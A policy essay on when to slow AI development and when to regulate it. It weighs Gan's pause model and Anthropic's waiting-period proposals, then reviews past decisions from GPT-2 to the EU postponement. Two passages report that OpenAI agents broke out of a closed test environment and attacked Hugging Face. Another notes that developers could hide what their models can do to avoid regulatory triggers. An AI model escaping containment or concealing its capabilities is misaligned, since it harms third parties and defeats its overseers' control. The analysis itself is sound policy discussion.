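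Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the value lost by keeping the promises. A regulator who was sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed could let the company learn for only 7.5 months and keep serving customers afterwards. This plan would lose 4.1% of five-year value and leave a risk of about 8%. The more cautious plan would leave a risk of 2% at the same productivity.

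The 18 months, the 75% and the year of delay are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not estimates from data. The project also judged the risk under stricter regulation to be 40%. Gan calculates the productivity of research from that figure by assuming that such regulation works like a 12-month pause. Other forecasts of catastrophe are far lower, with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. A lower starting risk would not change the minimum productivity, because Gan sets the ceiling in proportion to the risk. A slower course of development would matter more, because the plan would reduce five-year value by 43% if full speed took 36 months.

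### Why a late pause cannot repair earlier exposure

In Gan's model, a month's pause gives time for research that removes a share of all the hazard still to come, but it also adds a month of the current AI model's state hazard. At the start, the pause removes 0.119 and adds 0.002, so it is clearly worthwhile. By month 16 the two amounts are equal, because the current AI model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

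At full speed, a company faces a 29% chance of catastrophe by month 15, even though three quarters of the hazard comes later. A pause in month 15 could not remove that 29%, even if it made everything afterwards perfectly safe. It would also come too late to keep a promise to hold monthly hazard below Gan's ceiling, which the full-speed hazard passes in month 13.

Waiting to slow down can still be right if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, or if lessons from weak models do not apply to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause.

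| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still applies by the end | Best month to start | Fall in chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | all | 0 | 60 points |
| triples | all | 0 | 60 points |
| unchanged | half | 2 | 44 points |
| triples | half | 9 | 48 points |

Even in the last row, starting in month 9 improves on starting immediately by only 3 points. This differs from Bostrom's advice largely because the two models assume the danger arises at different times. In Bostrom's model, catastrophe comes with the launch, so a finished system does no harm while researchers study it before deployment, whereas in Gan's a powerful model is dangerous for every month it exists.

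A late pause is most attractive to a developer that can securely contain its finished model. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a closed test environment, which is a reason to doubt that developers can do this yet. An early pause helps only if researchers can learn things from today's models that will still hold for much stronger ones.

### The dispute over Anthropic's plan

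*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

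Anthropic itself is trying out a 14-day version of the wait, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the competition is.

The AI Futures Project thinks these measures would gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimates:

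| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months for fully automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The training delay achieves so little because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that researchers carry on with the previous model during a wait, and that this model is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement is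 not independent support.

Anthropic wanted the training pause to provide time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals match its developer's intentions. Days of delay are a poor measure of progress on either. If six weeks of work on these problems made the next model much safer, the pause was well worth losing two or three days of lead, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether the work had that effect.

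Another problem with waiting periods in Gan's scenario is that they slow research most late in development, when the newest model is far ahead of the one before and state risk is highest. A waiting period would have to last 21 months to delay development by a year, and it would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 7 percentage points. A year-long pause would lower it by 55 points if the freed computing power were spent on safety. But Gan does not count the benefit of the testing that companies could do before they rely on a new model, which is a large part of the appeal of waiting periods.

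Lifland and colleagues want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. They believe that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. A pause now would buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

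Their disagreement is largely about the quantity Gan identifies, which is how much safety a month of research produces. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, one year of delay is enough to cut the risk from 75% to 2%. But the company would have to devote most of its computing power to safety for 30 months and serve no customers during that time, which goes far beyond anything Amodei proposes. If safety research is half as productive, a year is too short for any plan to keep both of Gan's promises, and the case for an agreement with China becomes much stronger. However, Gan's results do not directly support a pause today, because the scenario starts only when AI can fully automate software engineering.

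David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some force against compulsory testing and audits, because Anthropic can bear their fixed costs more easily than a smaller rival can. It fits the waiting period less well, because a company far behind could keep improving its models while the leader waited. The rule would therefore use up the lead of whichever company was ahead, which could be Anthropic.

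## How past decisions on AI timing look now

In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge a surgeon's decision to operate on a man with heart disease. Everyone read the same odds of success, but people told that the patient had survived rated the decision more highly than people told that he had died, although the surgeon could not have known which would happen.

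Judging AI safeguards by their results can lead to the same mistake. Suppose one adviser gives a 20% chance that a new model will do serious harm, another gives 1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. If no harm follows, the observer should give the second adviser a 55% chance of being right (0.99 divided by 0.99 + 0.80). If harm does follow, the first adviser's chance rises to 95%. A disaster is therefore much stronger evidence about whether a precaution made sense than the absence of harm, which shows little.

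A fairer way to judge past decisions is to consider what probability of danger people could defend at the time, how burdensome the measure was, and whether a better version was available. Later events can still show that someone misjudged the burden or chose a rule that didn't work.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

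For nearly nine months, outside researchers could not study the full model. Withholding it gave protection for even less time, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published a similar model they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI's decision to delay publishing the weights of the full GPT-2 model was reasonable given what it knew. It could publish the weights later, but it could not recall them once they were out. A 5% chance of preventing serious misuse would justify the delay if that misuse would do more than 20 times as much harm as the delay. OpenAI said it wasn't sure the decision was right, but headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release" left out that doubt, and GPT-2 became a stock example of a false alarm. The damage to the credibility of later warnings may have been greater than the loss to research.

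### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that companies use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, and that governments impose a moratorium if companies refused. No major developer paused.

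Koh and Sanguanmoo, who proposed the adaptive speed limit, give two reasons for calling the letter premature in hindsight. The first is that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. This argues from the outcome, which is weak evidence by the calculation above. They also made the argument in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, though that attack did too little damage to vindicate the letter. Their second reason is that continued scaling has taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. This is a better argument because the signatories could have expected in 2023 that scaling would do so.

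The evidence available in March 2023 did not point to a catastrophe within six months. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059. Outside testers had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A six-month pause would therefore have burdened OpenAI very little, but it would also have removed very little immediate risk.

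The case for the pause depended mainly on the safety work to be done during it. If six months of joint work would have cut the risk of a later catastrophe from 5% to 4.9%, the pause would have been justified for anyone who thought a catastrophe more than 1,000 times as bad as a six-month delay. But companies could write safety rules without pausing, and Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy six months after the letter.

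The letter was also unclear about when a pause should end. It said people should develop powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and nobody was likely to be that confident within six months. The signatories had good reason to worry, but they made a weak case for pausing at that moment.

### The threshold in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. No known general-purpose model had reached 10^26. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that.

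President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was probably the first public model above the threshold. The government had therefore imposed the rule before it applied to any known model, and removed it at about the time it would have started to apply to one.

The threshold was also a poor measure of danger. On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to OpenAI's best on mathematics and coding. Training its base model had taken about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The order's drafters had allowed for this kind of mistake by telling the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly.

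A reporting rule with the wrong threshold does little damage, since the main loss is the information it fails to collect. Winter and Bullock's estimate of one email every few months was for a regulation under this order. If reporting cost $1 million a year in total, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping the government prevent a $1 billion loss would have been enough to justify it. Introducing the rule early was therefore reasonable. Revoking it saved very little, although Trump objected to the whole order, which ran to more than 100 pages and covered much more than reporting.

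### California's two bills

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for these models and be able to shut them down. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

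Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Seventeen days earlier, OpenAI had rated its o1-preview model a "medium" risk for biological and chemical weapons, the first time it had rated a model above "low" in that category.

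SB 1047 would have been well timed for that danger. It would have taken effect in January 2025, less than five months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections. But the bill came before anyone knew how to decide which models to cover. Newsom had objected to its size threshold, and his objection proved sound once DeepSeek showed how much a developer could achieve on a smaller budget.

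Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish their safety policies, and developers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not forbid releasing dangerous models. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but also counts computation used for further training after a model's first training run. A state agency must review the definitions every year.

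Waiting produced useful advice. In June 2025, experts appointed by Newsom recommended that developers be more transparent. But California had neither law for a year. During that time, Anthropic and OpenAI applied safeguards voluntarily, while xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and didn't publish the model's safety documentation until August.

Given what was known in 2024, Newsom had a reasonable case against the restrictions on release but a much weaker one against the reporting duties, which would have imposed little burden and produced evidence. Because the legislature had put both in one bill, he had to accept or reject them together. Passing them separately might have brought the reporting duties into force a year earlier.

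### The vote on state AI laws

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year version. Supporters of the moratorium feared that without it, companies would face 50 different sets of rules and fall behind China.

The proposed moratorium on state AI laws was hard to defend because it would have lasted ten years. Suppose there was a 50% chance that a danger requiring new law would appear in that time, and a 30% chance that Congress would then fail to act. The country would have a 15% chance of facing the danger without a law to address it. The moratorium would be worthwhile only if the lack of a law did less than about seven times as much harm as a decade of conflicting state rules. Rejecting the moratorium also left Congress free to override state laws later, once it had agreed on something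 to replace them.

Congress has been slow to agree. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and his administration proposed a national framework in March 2026. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) approves of the framework's light-touch approach, but says it lacks detail and warns that Congress may never enact all of it. The difficulty of reaching agreement supports the Senate's decision, although senators could have predicted that difficulty in 2025.

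States have made modest use of their freedom to regulate AI. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The article adds that recent assessments suggest US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Keeping the power to regulate was a good decision, even if states have not yet used it well.

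### The EU's postponement

The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

It gives two main reasons. The technical standards and guidance that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the European Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and published the first standard only in October 2026.

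When lawmakers fixed the original dates in 2024, they expected the standards to be ready 16 months before the rules were due to begin. That seemingly comfortable margin depended on a technical process they did not control. They could have tied the start of the rules to the publication of the standards, with a final deadline in case the standards were never finished. The Commission proposed something like this in 2025, but lawmakers preferred new fixed dates.

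By July 2026, a postponement was reasonable because companies had no standards to follow. It still left people exposed to existing dangers, such as biased hiring software. The Commission's highest estimate of the saving to businesses was €204 million. If a wrongly refused job or loan costs the applicant €2,000, working rules would have had to prevent about 102,000 such refusals during the postponement to outweigh that saving.

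Some of the exposure will also last beyond the new dates. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Each month of postponement therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first rules were due to start. The delay meant that companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, and it benefited those that had waited. If companies now expect another postponement, fewer will be ready in December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time, because its changes to the law are mostly cosmetic.

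The same regulation also added a ban that came late. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned companies from selling AI systems designed to make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The EU's reason was that these systems had spread since it adopted the original Act. DeepNude, an early app that "undressed" women in photographs, had appeared in June 2019, more than seven years before the ban took effect.

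### When is it too early to regulate?

Shortly after the Senate vote, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *A Moving Target* that nobody yet knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. The EU first aimed its Act at specific uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models, and then had to adjust those rules when developers began to rely on more computation when running their models. SB 1047's threshold would have had the same problem. Leicht still opposed the moratorium, because governments might suddenly need to act.

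Leicht doubts that lawmakers can learn in time which kind of AI they will have to regulate. Tracking who owns computer chips reveals little, because companies can use the same chips for many kinds of AI. Effects on jobs and economic growth are more informative but appear late, and a small gain in capability could suddenly have large effects.

He considers two ways around this. The first is to adopt reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside testing, which are useful whatever form AI takes. He thinks these are too small for the problem and too modest to attract political champions. The second is an if-then law, which stays inactive until AI passes some test, but this would need better tests than exist now. A vague condition would leave companies uncertain, but developers could train for a precise one or hide what their models can do. Politicians also get little credit for a law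 that does nothing at first.

Events have partly contradicted the political argument, since California passed SB 53, a law of the modest kind, within three months. The argument about design has held up better, since the reporting rules in this record have needed less rewriting than the EU's detailed duties, though most are too new for a firm comparison. Leicht wants reliable signs that a type of AI will last before governments pass comprehensive rules, but those signs may never come if the technology keeps changing. His advice therefore needs something like the review date in the earlier examples, after which lawmakers would act on the best available design.

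### What each side concludes

People who favour waiting can point to the changing thresholds and the EU's missed deadlines. Chisholm expects this pattern, arguing in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (2026) that many feared harms never happen and many real ones surprise everyone, so rules written in advance often miss the risks that matter. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that laws passed in fear tend to be brittle and to protect established companies. Both papers favour general law, such as liability for negligence, which courts can apply to new cases. Tyler Cowen also worries about excessive rules.

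The economist John Cochrane makes a broader case for waiting. *We Must Act Now*, a statement released by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in July 2026, called for urgent preparation for AI's effects on the economy. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it, along with other economists and AI researchers. Cochrane objected that it asked policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", as Axios reported. In a podcast for the Cato Institute, he said governments can respond to job losses if and when they occur. He pointed out that early aeroplanes were dangerous too, and that people made them safer as problems appeared. He blamed vague fears for holding back nuclear power and genetically modified crops for a generation.

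That reasoning works well for harms that are visible and arrive gradually, as job losses usually do. Aircraft became safer partly because crashes were easy to count and each killed a limited number of people. It works less well for a pathogen, or for published model weights, which nobody can take back. Even when a harm is familiar, people get hurt while lawmakers wait for it to become visible. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes comes close to meeting Chisholm's own test for a new law, which is to name the danger, show why existing law falls short and fit the remedy to it, but many people were harmed before the ban arrived.

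The case that the law has been too slow is much stronger for reporting duties, which impose little burden, than for restrictions on release. SB 53 took effect seven months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and the Commission could not enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models until 14 months after that release. But a rule that follows a capability is not necessarily late. If a restriction would do nearly as much harm as the danger it guards against, it should start only when that danger is almost certain.

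People who think a law came too early and people who think it came too late are often both right, because one side is asking whether anyone knew which rule would work and the other whether the danger had arrived. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) rejects the choice between too early and too late, since governments can change a rule as they learn. Past decisions only partly support this. Biden's executive order provided for updates, but the next president revoked it, and the EU needed a new regulation to change the dates in its own law.

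The sides also lack a common record of harm, so each can choose the cases that suit it. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) proposes a standardised system for tracking AI's harms, with independent checks. Even six independent false alarms would raise the cautious observer's confidence in the 1% adviser only from 50% to 78%. The decisions here were not independent, and not all of them were false alarms.

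| Decision | Early or late for the danger? | Early or late for knowledge and control? | Reasonable at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 staged release, 2019 | Early | Early: misuse was poorly understood, but OpenAI still controlled the weights | Yes |
| Six-month pause, 2023 (proposed) | Early for a catastrophe | Early: no agreed safety rules or condition for ending the pause | Worry yes, date doubtful |
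| Reporting threshold, 2023 | Early | Early: computation proved a poor measure | Yes, because it cost little |
| Revocation of that threshold, 2025 | Removed about when it began to matter | Gave up a source of evidence | Weak case on timing |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Slightly early for biological weapons | Early: the size threshold soon looked doubtful | Veto defensible for release limits, weak for reporting |
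| SB 53, in force 2026 | Probably late for biological weapons | Suitable for gathering evidence, late for weights already published | Yes, though reporting could have started sooner |
| Ten-year ban on state laws, 2025 (rejected) | Could have made state laws late | Early: no federal replacement existed | Rejection yes |
| EU high-risk rules, now 2027 and 2028 | Late for existing harms such as biased hiring | Early: the original dates came before the standards | Postponement yes, original planning doubtful |
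| EU ban on sexual deepfakes, 2026 | Late | Late for tools already in circulation | Yes, but overdue |
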